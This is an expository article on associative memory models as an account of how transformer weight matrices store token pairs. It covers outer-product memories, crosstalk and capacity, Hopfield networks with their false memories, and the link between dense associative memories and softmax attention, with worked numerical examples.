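# Associative memory models of storage and recall in transformer networks

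## How a weight matrix can store pairs of tokens

An associative memory returns a stored item when given a cue. The cue may be the item's partner, such as a face that goes with a name, or a damaged copy of the item itself. Engineers and neuroscientists have studied mathematical models of such memories since the 1960s, and theorists have recently applied them to the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" must store that pairing somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The theory treats a single table of weights, or weight matrix, as a memory for pairs of vectors. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for France should give a vector close to the one for Paris. Theorists can then calculate how many pairs fit, which fail first and how training stores them, and compare the results with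 real models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of d learned numbers that represents it as input. For example, d is 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a vector late in the stack is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

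A layer has two parts, and the first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. In the single-head form that Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, use, attention scores the current position t against each position s up to and including t:

score(s, t) = (W_K x_s)ᵀ (W_Q x_t) = x_sᵀ (W_Kᵀ W_Q) x_t

Here x_s and x_t are the vectors at the two positions, and W_K and W_Q are the key and query matrices. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Attention then averages the vectors x_s with these weights, multiplies the average by a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to x_t. Because the matrices work in pairs, it is convenient to treat each product as one matrix, a grouping that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework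 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The key-query matrix W_KᵀW_Q determines how much weight each position receives, and the output-value matrix W_O W_V determines what each position contributes.

The second part is the MLP, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (such as setting negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

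After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the final vector with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector. These inner products are the tokens' scores, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts all the matrices to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

Transformers use the same operation in many places. A matrix W links two families of vectors, and the number vᵀWe measures how well a vector v from one family matches a vector e from the other. In the key-query matrix, the two vectors represent a pair of positions. At the output, they represent an input token and a candidate answer.

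### Adding pairs into one matrix

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) illustrates the storage problem with countries and their capitals. Write e for the embedding of a country and u for the unembedding of its capital. The outer product u eᵀ is a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th number of u times the k-th number of e. Multiplied by any vector v, it gives u times the inner product e·v. In other words, it returns u, scaled by how far v resembles e. An outer-product memory simply adds one such matrix for each stored pair:

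W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Suppose d = 2, and let France be (1, 0), Japan (0, 1), Paris (0, 1) and Tokyo (1, 0). The France–Paris product has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), the Japan–Tokyo product has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their sum W has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying W by France gives (0, 1), which is exactly Paris, so Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores 0.

*Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) analysed this rule and showed that recall is perfect when the cue vectors are orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two different cues is zero. *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) arrived at a similar model from biology, in which the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities. This is the Hebbian rule, and in the form above it gives every stored pair a weight of one.

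A plane has room for only two orthogonal directions, so a third country has to overlap with the others. France stays at (1, 0), Japan moves to (0.6, 0.8) and the USA is at (0.6, −0.8). Paris and Tokyo stay where they were, and Washington is at (0.8, −0.6). Every vector still has length one. The three outer products now add up to a matrix with rows (1.08, 0.16) and (0.64, 0.48), and multiplying it by France gives (1.08, 0.64). The scores break down by stored pair as follows.

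| Contribution when the cue is France | Paris | Tokyo | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| France–Paris | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Japan–Tokyo | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| USA–Washington | −0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total score | 0.64 | 1.08 | 0.48 |

Tokyo has the highest score, so the memory returns the wrong capital for France, even though the matrix stores the France–Paris pair at full strength. The memory also returns Tokyo for the USA, and it returns the correct capital for Japan by a margin of 0.008.

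### Signal and crosstalk

What went wrong is easiest to see in the recalled vector. For a cue e_x it is

W e_x = u_x + Σ (e_i·e_x) u_i, where the sum runs over all the other pairs i.

The first term is the signal, the answer that belongs to the cue. The rest is crosstalk, Kohonen's word for what the other pairs add because their cues are not orthogonal to this one. In the example, the signal is (0, 1) and the crosstalk is (1.08, −0.36). Kohonen noted that crosstalk may have the same sign as the stored data or the opposite one. Here both hurt recall, because the crosstalk subtracts 0.36 from Paris and adds 1.08 to Tokyo.

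When pairs are weighted equally, interference can make a wrong answer score higher than the right one only if the matrix stores at least three pairs. Suppose it stores two, all vectors have length one, the cues overlap by a and the answers by b. The right answer then scores 1 + ab and the wrong one a + b. The difference is (1 − a)(1 − b), which is never negative, so the wrong answer cannot score higher. With three or more pairs, several overlaps that would be harmless alone can add up on the same wrong answer. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) also uses three pairs to illustrate this failure.

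### Why random vectors hardly overlap

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a memory with more than d pairs must have some overlap between its vectors. In high dimension, random vectors almost always overlap only slightly. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) works through the case of two vectors whose entries are each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss. Their inner product is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d. The sum has mean zero and variance 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.036 for d = 768. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a geometric version of the argument, treating one vector as the north pole of a sphere. In high dimension, almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so the second vector is almost certainly near a right angle to the first.

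If every overlap must stay below some tolerance ε, the number of vectors that can share the space grows exponentially with d, a fact that *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993. A standard bound puts the chance that one random pair exceeds ε at no more than 2exp(−dε²/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that a random set of up to about exp(dε²/4) vectors can meet the tolerance.

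At realistic sizes, the exponential formula can give fewer vectors than its growth rate suggests. With ε = 0.1 and GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, it gives about 20 trillion. With 768 dimensions it gives only six, even though 768 orthogonal vectors exist. Luisto found the same problem with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and used simulation instead. His best arrangement of 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions kept every overlap below 0.083. A space of this size can therefore hold at least ten times as many nearly orthogonal vectors as it has dimensions, though not astronomically many at that tolerance.

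Small overlaps add up when a memory stores many pairs. When the cue is e_x, each other pair typically adds about 1/d to a wrong answer's score, which is the product of an overlap between cues and an overlap between answers. With N pairs and random signs, the total grows only as √N, to about √N/d. For 10,000 pairs in 768 dimensions, that is 0.13, against a signal of 1. Even the highest-scoring of 10,000 wrong answers, at roughly four times the typical value, scores below the right one. This rough estimate suggests that the number of pairs can rise well past d and towards d² before crosstalk overwhelms the signal, though finding the exact capacity takes a more careful calculation.

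All of this assumes random embeddings, and real ones depart seriously from that assumption. Luisto measured the cosines (inner products after scaling to length one) between the input embeddings of several models. For the smallest GPT-2, the average was 0.27. Cosines between random vectors in 768 dimensions average zero, and their typical size is less than a seventh of 0.27. Such a large positive average means that the embeddings share a common component, which in a plain outer-product memory would add the same unwanted vector to every recall. However, the matrices inside a transformer mostly receive sums of embeddings and earlier outputs, and these figures do not measure the overlaps between those sums.

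### Completing a pattern and finding its partner

"Associative memory" refers to two tasks. In one, the cue is a damaged version of a stored item, and the memory has to repair it. A Hopfield network does this by storing patterns as low points of an energy function, as *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes, and updating its state until it settles in one. In the other, the cue and the answer are different things, such as a country and its capital, and a single multiplication produces the answer.

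Kohonen's general rule, published in 1972, stores a cue paired with separate data. If the data are the cue itself, the matrix completes patterns, and any known part of an item can serve as the cue. He tested this with two patterns on a grid of 140 points, storing them in 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the full matrix's 19,600. Cues that closely resembled a stored pattern recalled most of it, with gaps that he attributed to the missing connections. Transformers mainly store pairs of different items, since the answer to a factual question, such as Paris for the capital of France, does not resemble the question.

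The definition of successful recall also varies, and this matters more for capacity. The strict definition requires We_x to equal u_x in every coordinate. Kohonen (1973) replaced the plain sum of outer products with the matrix that minimises the squared error, which removes crosstalk completely if the cues are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). More than d cues cannot be linearly independent. In the example with three countries, France = (Japan + USA) / 1.2. Any matrix preserves that relation, so exact recall would require Paris = (Tokyo + Washington) / 1.2. The right-hand side is (1.5, −0.5), but Paris is at (0, 1), so no matrix can store all three pairs exactly.

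A language model only needs a vector that scores higher with Paris than with any other token, and this vector need not equal the one for Paris. Choosing the token with the highest score is called argmax decoding, and requiring that token to be the correct one is called top-1 retrieval. Under this requirement, the three pairs do fit in two dimensions. The matrix with rows (0, 5) and (1, 4) works. It sends France to (0, 1), where Paris scores highest. It sends Japan to (4, 3.8), which is far from Tokyo's own vector, but Tokyo still scores highest at 4, ahead of Paris at 3.8. It sends the USA to (−4, −2.6), where all three scores are negative and Washington's is the highest at −1.64. The earlier failure was therefore due to the Hebbian rule, since a matrix of this size can store all three pairs.

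Kohonen's paper already uses a version of argmax to sort patterns into classes. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) attribute much of a weight matrix's capacity to argmax. A d-by-d matrix can hold on the order of d² pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, when recall only has to pick the right token from a fixed set. That falls to the order of d when recall must match the target vector, so a capacity figure means little without the retrieval requirement.

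### How often each pair occurs, and how much information it carries

Some pairs matter more than others because they occur more often. In language, this pattern is described by Zipf's law, which says that the probability of the x-th most common item is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the Zipf exponent. For words, α is close to 1. In the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of all words and "of," the second most common word, about 3.5%.

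The larger the exponent α, the more occurrences a small memory can cover by storing only the most common items. If α = 2, the ten most frequent items account for 94% of occurrences, however long the list. If α = 1 and there are a million items, the top ten account for only 20%. Theoretical work often assumes an exponent above 1, as *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* does, partly because the probabilities over an infinite list can't sum to 1 otherwise. Under this assumption, rare items make up a smaller share of occurrences than they do in word counts. Whether facts follow the same exponent as words has to be measured separately.

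Any storage scheme also needs at least N log₂ M bits to recall the answers to N cues perfectly, if each answer is drawn at random from M possibilities. There are M^N possible tables of answers, and each needs its own memory state. A memory of B bits has only 2^B states, so 2^B must be at least M^N, which means that B must be at least N log₂ M. A million cues with 1,024 possible answers each therefore need at least ten million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that takes at least 625,000 weights, slightly more than one 768-by-768 matrix contains.

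Nichani and colleagues extend the counting argument to memories too small to store every pair. With B bits, a learner can at best store the answers for the B/log₂ M most frequent cues. Its expected loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) is therefore at least log M times the total probability of the remaining cues. If cue frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α > 1, this lower bound is proportional to B^(1 − α). Ten times as many bits reduce it by 90% if α = 2, but by only about 20% if α = 1.1.

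The argument is based on a count of bits, which gives a count of weights only if each weight has limited precision. Mathematicians have constructed networks that memorise N arbitrary labels with about √N weights, but each of those weights needs about √N bits. The argument also assumes that the answers are random. If a rule links cues to answers, the model can store the rule in far less space. Nichani and colleagues leave the embeddings out of the count, reasoning that the whole network shares them and they can't be adjusted to suit a single memory.

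### The hypothesis

The hypothesis being tested is that the weight matrices of trained transformers behave like these memories. If the embeddings and the unembeddings each span the whole space, any d-by-d matrix, even a random one, can be written as a weighted sum of their outer products. The hypothesis therefore has to claim more than that a trained matrix can be written this way. It must claim that the large weights in the sum belong to pairs of tokens that are associated in the training data, and that the model's errors and limits result from crosstalk between those pairs.

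Bietti and colleagues supported the outer-product view by showing that when the embeddings stay fixed, each step of gradient descent on a matrix trained to predict tokens adds a weighted sum of these outer products. Work on full-sized models suggests something similar. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva and colleagues (2021) interpreted the MLP as a store of keys and values. Meng and colleagues (2022) intervened on the internals of language models and identified the middle-layer MLPs as the main store of facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews both papers alongside the outer-product view.

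The main doubt about the limit of d² pairs is that it assumes fixed embeddings, whereas real training changes them too. Cabannes and colleagues point out that if the embeddings can be adjusted freely, a matrix can store any number of pairs, because the vectors can carry the answers. The limit would then be a poor measure of what a model has learned. Nichani and colleagues prove their results for a one-layer transformer and leave open how far larger models rely on such memories, if they do at all.

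## The Hopfield network: attractors, crosstalk and false memories

The Hopfield network uses the outer-product rule to complete damaged patterns. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network of two-valued units, each connected to every other. The network starts in a state that resembles a stored pattern and updates one unit at a time until no update would change any unit. If recall works, the final state is the stored pattern. A state that the network settles into from nearby states is called an attractor.

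### Units, weights and energy

Hopfield's units took the values 0 and 1. Most later work uses −1 and +1, which he found doubles the amount a network can store at a given accuracy. Suppose the network has d units with values s_1 to s_d and stores N patterns, and let x_i(k) be the value of unit i in pattern k. The weights are

W_ij = (1/d) Σ_k x_i(k) x_j(k) for i ≠ j, and W_ii = 0

The weight between two units is positive if they agree in more patterns than they disagree in. The weight matrix is a Hebbian outer-product memory that associates each pattern with itself, scaled by 1/d and with zeros on the diagonal.

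To update its state, the network picks a unit i at random and computes the unit's field, h_i = Σ_j W_ij s_j. The unit becomes +1 if the field is positive and −1 if it is negative. Hopfield showed that these updates can never raise the energy

E = −½ Σ_ij W_ij s_i s_j

The weights are symmetric (W_ij = W_ji), so the energy terms that contain s_i add up to −s_i h_i. An update flips unit i only if s_i and the field h_i have opposite signs, so the flip changes these terms from +|h_i| to −|h_i|. All other terms stay the same, so each flip lowers the energy by 2|h_i|. Since the network has only 2^d states, it must eventually stop flipping.

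The proof relies on symmetric weights and on updating one unit at a time. If two units with a positive weight between them start at +1 and −1 and update simultaneously, they swap values forever. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights. Most runs still ended in a stable state, though a few alternated between two states or wandered around a small region of state space.

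### Recalling a damaged pattern

Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns, A and B, and the cue is A with unit 1 flipped. The table splits each unit's field into the parts that come from A and from B, with all values multiplied by eight to avoid fractions.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
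| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cue | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Field from A (× 8) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Field from B (× 8) | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Total field (× 8) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | −6 | −2 | −6 | −2 |

Only unit 1 has a value that differs in sign from its field, so it is the only unit that can flip. When it does, the energy falls from −1.5 to −3 and the network reaches A, where every unit has the same sign as its field. Pattern B's contribution, the crosstalk, brings units 3, 6 and 8 closer to flipping but is too weak to flip them.

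A cue with more errors may not recall A. If units 1 and 3 are both wrong, the cue differs in two places from both A and the reverse of B, which is B with every sign flipped. Units 1, 3, 6 and 8 then disagree with their fields. The network recalls A if unit 1 or 3 updates before units 6 and 8, and otherwise ends at the reverse of B. In Hopfield's simulations, an ambiguous start similarly led at random to one of the memories it most resembled. His network with 30 units and five patterns reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when up to five units were wrong. With 12 wrong, the rate was about 20%, twice what chance would give.

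### Crosstalk at a single unit

A basic requirement is that the network should stay put when it starts exactly at a stored pattern. If the state is pattern 1, the field at unit i is

h_i = (1 − 1/d) x_i(1) + (1/d) Σ_{k≠1} Σ_{j≠i} x_i(k) x_j(k) x_j(1)

The first term is the signal, which is close to the correct value of +1 or −1. The second is the crosstalk from the other N − 1 patterns. If the patterns are random, the crosstalk is a sum of (N − 1)(d − 1) independent terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d. Its mean is zero and its variance is (N − 1)(d − 1)/d², or about N/d. By the central limit theorem, the sum is approximately Gaussian when N and d are large.

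The unit flips only if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than it. The probability is that of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation √(N/d) exceeding 1:

P(flip) ≈ ½ [1 − erf(√(d/2N))]

Here erf is the error function, which measures areas under the Gaussian curve. The probability is about 0.08% when N/d is 0.1 and 1.3% when N/d is 0.2. For 0/1 units, the crosstalk is √2 times as large relative to the signal. Hopfield's version of the formula gave an error probability of 0.91% per unit for 100 units and 10 patterns, so about 40% of the patterns should have had no errors. In his simulation, about 60% had none.

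The formula covers only the first update. As the textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* points out, one wrong unit makes further errors more likely, so the final error rate can be much higher.

### Two measures of capacity

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where the network ends up after all its updates. They measured success by the overlap m, the average of s_i x_i(1) over all units, which is 1 for perfect recall and about 0 for an unrelated state. Errors reduce the signal from 1 to m. They also change the state's small overlaps with the other patterns, which raises the variance of the crosstalk from N/d to rN/d, with r greater than 1. In a stable state, the errors that the crosstalk causes must be the same errors that determine m and r. This gives m = erf(y), where y = m/√(2rN/d),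 and a second equation for r. The lecture notes *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model* combine the two into

N/d = ½ [erf(y)/y − (2/√π) exp(−y²)]²

The right-hand side peaks at about 0.138, near y = 1.5. A network with more than 0.138d patterns therefore has no solution in which the final state resembles the stored pattern. Recall is still good at the limit, where the overlap is 0.967, so about 1.6% of the units are wrong (Amit and colleagues give 1.5%). The one-step formula predicts only 0.36% at the same N/d, so most of the errors come from feedback between units.

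Other theorists had found a much lower limit because they required every unit to be correct. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (McEliece et al., 1987) proved that a network can store at most about d/(2 ln d) patterns if it must recall most of them exactly, and about d/(4 ln d) if it must recall all of them exactly.

Both constants follow from the flip probability, which is roughly √(N/2πd) exp(−d/2N) when N/d is small. At N = d/(2 ln d), the exponential factor equals 1/d, which is just small enough for the expected number of errors in a pattern of d units to approach zero as d grows. To recall all N patterns perfectly, the network must avoid errors in N × d values. At N = d/(4 ln d), the exponential factor falls to 1/d², which is small enough for the expected number of errors across all these values to approach zero too.

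For a network of 1,000 units, the limits are as follows.

| Retrieval requirement | Limit | Patterns for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with a small share of wrong units | 0.138d | 138 |
| Exact recall of most patterns | d/(2 ln d) | 72 |
| Exact recall of every pattern | d/(4 ln d) | 36 |

With 138 patterns, the first round of updates flips about four units per pattern, and about 16 units per pattern are wrong once the network settles. With 72 patterns, the first round produces about 0.1 errors per pattern on average, so roughly nine patterns in ten are perfectly stable. With 36 patterns, the chance of any error among the 36,000 stored values is about 1 in 400.

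Amit and colleagues used their result to reconcile the two limits. In a network of d units, the number of wrong units approaches zero only below d/(2 ln d) patterns, but the fraction of units that are wrong stays small up to 0.138d. The gap between the limits widens slowly as the network grows. A network of a million units could store 138,000 patterns if a small share of units could be wrong in each, but only about 36,000 if most patterns had to be recalled without error.

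The figure of 0.138 comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and Amit and colleagues expected the true limit to be slightly higher. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, proved that the number of stored patterns can grow in proportion to d. If N is a small enough fraction of d, a network that starts from a damaged pattern ends close to the original.

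### False memories

The energy argument guarantees that the network stops, but it may stop at a spurious state, or false memory, which is an attractor that nobody stored. The simplest kind is the reverse of a stored pattern. Flipping every unit also flips every field, so if a pattern is stable, its reverse is too, even in a network that stores only one pattern.

Another kind of false memory mixes an odd number of patterns. In a mixture of three, each unit takes the value that at least two of the patterns share. The mixture agrees with each pattern on about three-quarters of the units, which gives an overlap of 0.5 with each. Where the three patterns disagree, the signal is only 0.5, compared with 1 for a stored pattern, so crosstalk destroys mixtures sooner. Amit and colleagues found that mixtures of three are stable only when N/d is below about 0.03, and larger mixtures require even lower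 values. At N/d = 0.02, a network of 1,000 units has 20 patterns but 9,120 possible mixtures of three, counting those that include reversed patterns. Mixtures of an even number of patterns fail because the patterns split evenly at many units. Mixing can also help a Hopfield network generalize, since a mixture of several noisy copies of a pattern can be closer to the original than any one copy is.

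Random noise in the updates can remove mixtures while leaving the patterns intact. *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), a companion paper by the same three physicists, reports that mixtures in a network with few patterns are stable only if the noise is below 46% of the level that destroys the patterns.

Spin-glass states have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern. They are named after disordered magnets, whose atoms can freeze into many irregular arrangements. Amit and colleagues found these states at every value of N/d. When N/d is close to zero, their energy is about −0.32 per unit, well above the −0.5 of a stored pattern. This energy falls as N/d rises, and above N/d = 0.051 it is lower than that of the stored patterns. The patterns are still attractors because high energy barriers surround them.

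| N/d | Patterns for d = 1,000 | Stable states |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Up to 30 | Patterns, their reverses, mixtures and spin-glass states |
| 0.03 to 0.051 | 30 to 51 | Patterns, their reverses and spin-glass states, with the patterns lowest in energy |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | 51 to 138 | The same, but with spin-glass states lowest in energy |
| Above 0.138 | More than 138 | Spin-glass states |

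In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five patterns, about 85% of random starts ended at a stored pattern or its reverse. Another 10% ended in states with no obvious meaning, and the remaining 5% stopped very close to a stored pattern.

These results assume random patterns, and similar patterns interfere more. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units and made two of them increasingly similar. When the two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, they were usually still distinct, but their attractors had shifted. When they differed in only 10, they often merged into one attractor.

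### Past the limit

Recall collapses abruptly when the network stores more than 0.138d patterns. In the theory for large networks, the overlap between the recalled state and the stored pattern drops from 0.967 to zero, and the network can no longer recall any pattern, including those it recalled accurately before the last few were added. Some states that partly resemble a pattern may survive, but Amit and colleagues expected even a little noise to destroy them quickly.

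Hopfield found that restricting each unscaled weight to whole numbers between −3 and 3 preserves the newest patterns. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and crosstalk increases slightly. He also found that an overloaded network could usually recognise patterns it could no longer recall. With 500 patterns in 100 units, none was stable, but units changed more slowly when the network started from a stored pattern than from an unfamiliar state.

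### What carries over to transformers

Crosstalk and overload also occur in any transformer matrix that works as an outer-product memory, but the amount of crosstalk depends on how the model reads the result. A Hopfield network sets each unit separately, and the crosstalk in each unit has a variance of about N/d. A token's score combines all d coordinates of the recalled vector, and its crosstalk has a variance of only about N/d², the square of the earlier estimate of √N/d.

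*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) contrasts the Hopfield network's capacity of 0.14d patterns with the roughly d²/ln d pairs that a matrix can hold under top-1 retrieval. The capacities differ partly because a random Hopfield pattern contains d bits, whereas choosing one of N answers takes only log₂ N bits. The total stored is proportional to d² bits in both cases.

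Transformers do not have the Hopfield network's attractors. A transformer multiplies a vector by a given weight matrix once in a forward pass, rather than feeding the result back through the same matrix until it settles. Stacking layers doesn't add this feedback, because each layer normally has its own weights. The energy argument also requires a symmetric matrix, and a transformer's weight matrices need not be symmetric.

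Without repeated updates, nothing corrects errors in the recalled vector. Hopfield illustrated the effect of these updates with a cue made of 60% of one stored input and 40% of another. A linear memory returns the two outputs mixed in the same proportions, while his network would probably settle on the first. A language model picks the highest-scoring token, but the vector itself stays mixed. The model can return the wrong token, but it cannot settle into a mixture or a spin-glass state as a Hopfield network can.

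The collapse at 0.138d also depends on feedback, in which wrong units cause further errors. The probability that a unit flips in one step rises smoothly through the same point, so this threshold does not predict when a transformer's matrix will fail. The dense associative memory, a later relative of the Hopfield network, does have attractors, and its update rule can take the same form as softmax attention.

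## Softmax attention read as a memory lookup

In an overloaded Hopfield network, the small contributions of many unrelated patterns add up and outweigh that of the correct pattern. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, reduced this interference by making the energy drop more steeply near each stored pattern. Their dense associative memory can store far more patterns than it has units. Making the drop exponential links this model to softmax attention.

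### Steeper energies

Let x(k)·s be the inner product of stored pattern k and the state s. It equals d when the two match and is typically about √d in size when they are unrelated. Krotov and Hopfield gave the network the energy

E = −Σ_k F(x(k)·s), with F(z) = z^n

Apart from constants, n = 2 gives the Hopfield network. A matching pattern then contributes d² to the sum, and an unrelated one contributes about d. With n = 3, the contributions are d³ and about d^1.5, so the matching pattern stands out much more.

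The capacity follows from a comparison of signal and noise when the network starts at a stored pattern. Flipping one unit lowers that pattern's inner product from d to d − 2, which raises the energy by d^n − (d − 2)^n, or about 2n d^(n−1). The other patterns change the energy by a random amount with mean zero and a variance of about 4n² (2n − 3)!! N d^(n−1), where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. The signal therefore exceeds the noise as long as N is a small enough multiple of d^(n−1). If every unit of a pattern must be correct, the limit is about

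N = d^(n−1) / (2 (2n − 3)!! ln d)

For 1,000 units, this gives 72 patterns when n = 2 (the Hopfield network), about 24,000 when n = 3 and 4.8 million when n = 4.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, replaced the power with an exponential, F(z) = exp(z). They proved that the network can store N = exp(gd) random patterns and repair cues in which a random share ρ of the units is wrong, provided that

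g < ½ I(1 − 2ρ), where I(x) = ½ [(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

One update per unit is enough to recall a stored pattern, with a probability that approaches one as the number of units, d, grows. The limit is 2^(d/2) patterns for perfect cues, but it falls quickly as the cues get worse. For 100 units, the formula gives a limit of about 10^15 patterns with perfect cues, 98 million if 10% of the units are wrong, and only about 690 if 25% are wrong.

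### One update equals one attention step

These networks have two-valued units, whereas transformers work with real numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, carried the exponential version over to real-valued vectors. Leaving out constants, the energy of their modern Hopfield network in state q is

E(q) = ½ q·q − (1/β) ln Σ_k exp(β x(k)·q)

The first term stops the state from growing without limit. The second term is low when q resembles a stored pattern. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the best match dominates the others.

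The update rule comes from minimising a simpler function that lies above this energy. The gradient of the logarithm term, without its minus sign, is Σ_k a_k x(k), an average of the stored patterns with softmax weights

a_k = exp(β x(k)·q) / Σ_j exp(β x(j)·q)

With its minus sign, the logarithm term is concave, so it never rises above its tangent. Replacing it with the tangent at the current state q gives an upper bound on the energy of any new state q′:

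E(q′) ≤ ½ q′·q′ − q′·Σ_k a_k x(k) + constant

The two sides are equal at q′ = q, and the right-hand side is lowest at q′ = Σ_k a_k x(k). Moving there can never raise the energy, so the update is

q_new = Σ_k a_k x(k)

This update takes the form of attention when the stored patterns are the keys W_K x_s, the state is the query W_Q x_t, and β is 1/√d_k, the factor by which standard transformers scale their attention scores. Here d_k is the number of entries in a key. The remaining difference is that attention averages separate value vectors, while the Hopfield update averages the stored patterns themselves. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) therefore limits the exact match to a single attention head whose projection matrices are all the identity. With separate values, the output is an average of those values rather than a cleaner copy of the query, so feeding it back in would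 not necessarily lower the energy.

### How many patterns fit

Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if it has a surrounding sphere, separate from the other patterns' spheres, in which every starting state converges to the same single fixed point. Their capacity theorem assumes random patterns on a sphere of radius K√(d − 1) and an accepted failure probability p. With probability 1 − p, the network can store at least

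N = √p c^((d−1)/4)

patterns. Here c = b/W₀(exp(a + ln b)), with b = 2K²β/5 and a = 2[1 + ln(2βK²p(d − 1))]/(d − 1). W₀ is the Lambert function, which gives the w that solves w exp(w) = z. The theorem also requires c to be at least (2/√p)^(4/(d−1)).

In small networks this guarantee is weak. The two cases that accompany the theorem both use β = 1 and p = 0.001. With K = 3 and 20 dimensions, c is 3.15 and the bound is about 7 patterns. With K = 1 and 75 dimensions, c is 1.37 and the bound is about 11. Because the bound grows exponentially with dimension, it reaches about 10^30 for K = 1 and 1,000 dimensions.

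Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, used statistical physics to find sharper limits for the same network. They again wrote N = exp(gd) and calculated when the matching pattern's exponential exceeds the sum of all the others. For patterns spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, the network recalls every pattern below a single threshold in g and almost none above it. The threshold grows without limit as β increases, roughly as g = ½ ln β, but recall then works only from closer to each pattern. If the patterns instead have independent Gaussian entries, their lengths vary, and a longer pattern's exponential can exceed that of a shorter matching pattern. The network then recalls a typical pattern up to g = 0.5 when β is at least 1, but recall of all patterns is proven only up to g = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17.

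Both results assume that β stays fixed as d grows, but attention's β shrinks as 1/√d. For random keys of squared length d, the matching key then has an exponent of √d, while unrelated keys typically have exponents of magnitude around 1. The matching key therefore outweighs all the others combined only until N reaches roughly exp(√d), as Lucibello and Mézard also found. For a head with 64 dimensions, that is about 3,000 keys. Training can raise this limit by making keys and queries longer, which has the same effect as increasing β.

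### Three patterns at different inverse temperatures

When patterns are too similar for the current β, the network averages them. Suppose it stores the unit vectors A = (0.96, 0.28), B = (0.96, −0.28) and C = (−1, 0), of which A and B are close together. The table shows what happens when the network starts exactly at A or C.

| β | First weights on A, B and C, starting at A | Final state from A | Final state from C |
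|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | (0.33, 0) | (0.33, 0) |
| 5 | 0.69, 0.31, 0.00 | (0.96, 0) | (−1.00, 0) |
| 50 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | (0.96, 0.28) | (−1.00, 0) |

At β = 0.1, the weights are almost equal and both starts end near (0.31, 0), the average of all three patterns. At β = 5, the network recalls C but merges A and B into their average. A fixed point like this, which averages several similar patterns, is called a metastable state. Mixtures in a Hopfield network, by contrast, can combine patterns that have nothing in common. A and B separate once β exceeds 1/0.28², or about 12.8, and at β = 50 the network recalls A almost perfectly. Recall is never exact because softmax gives every pattern some weight.

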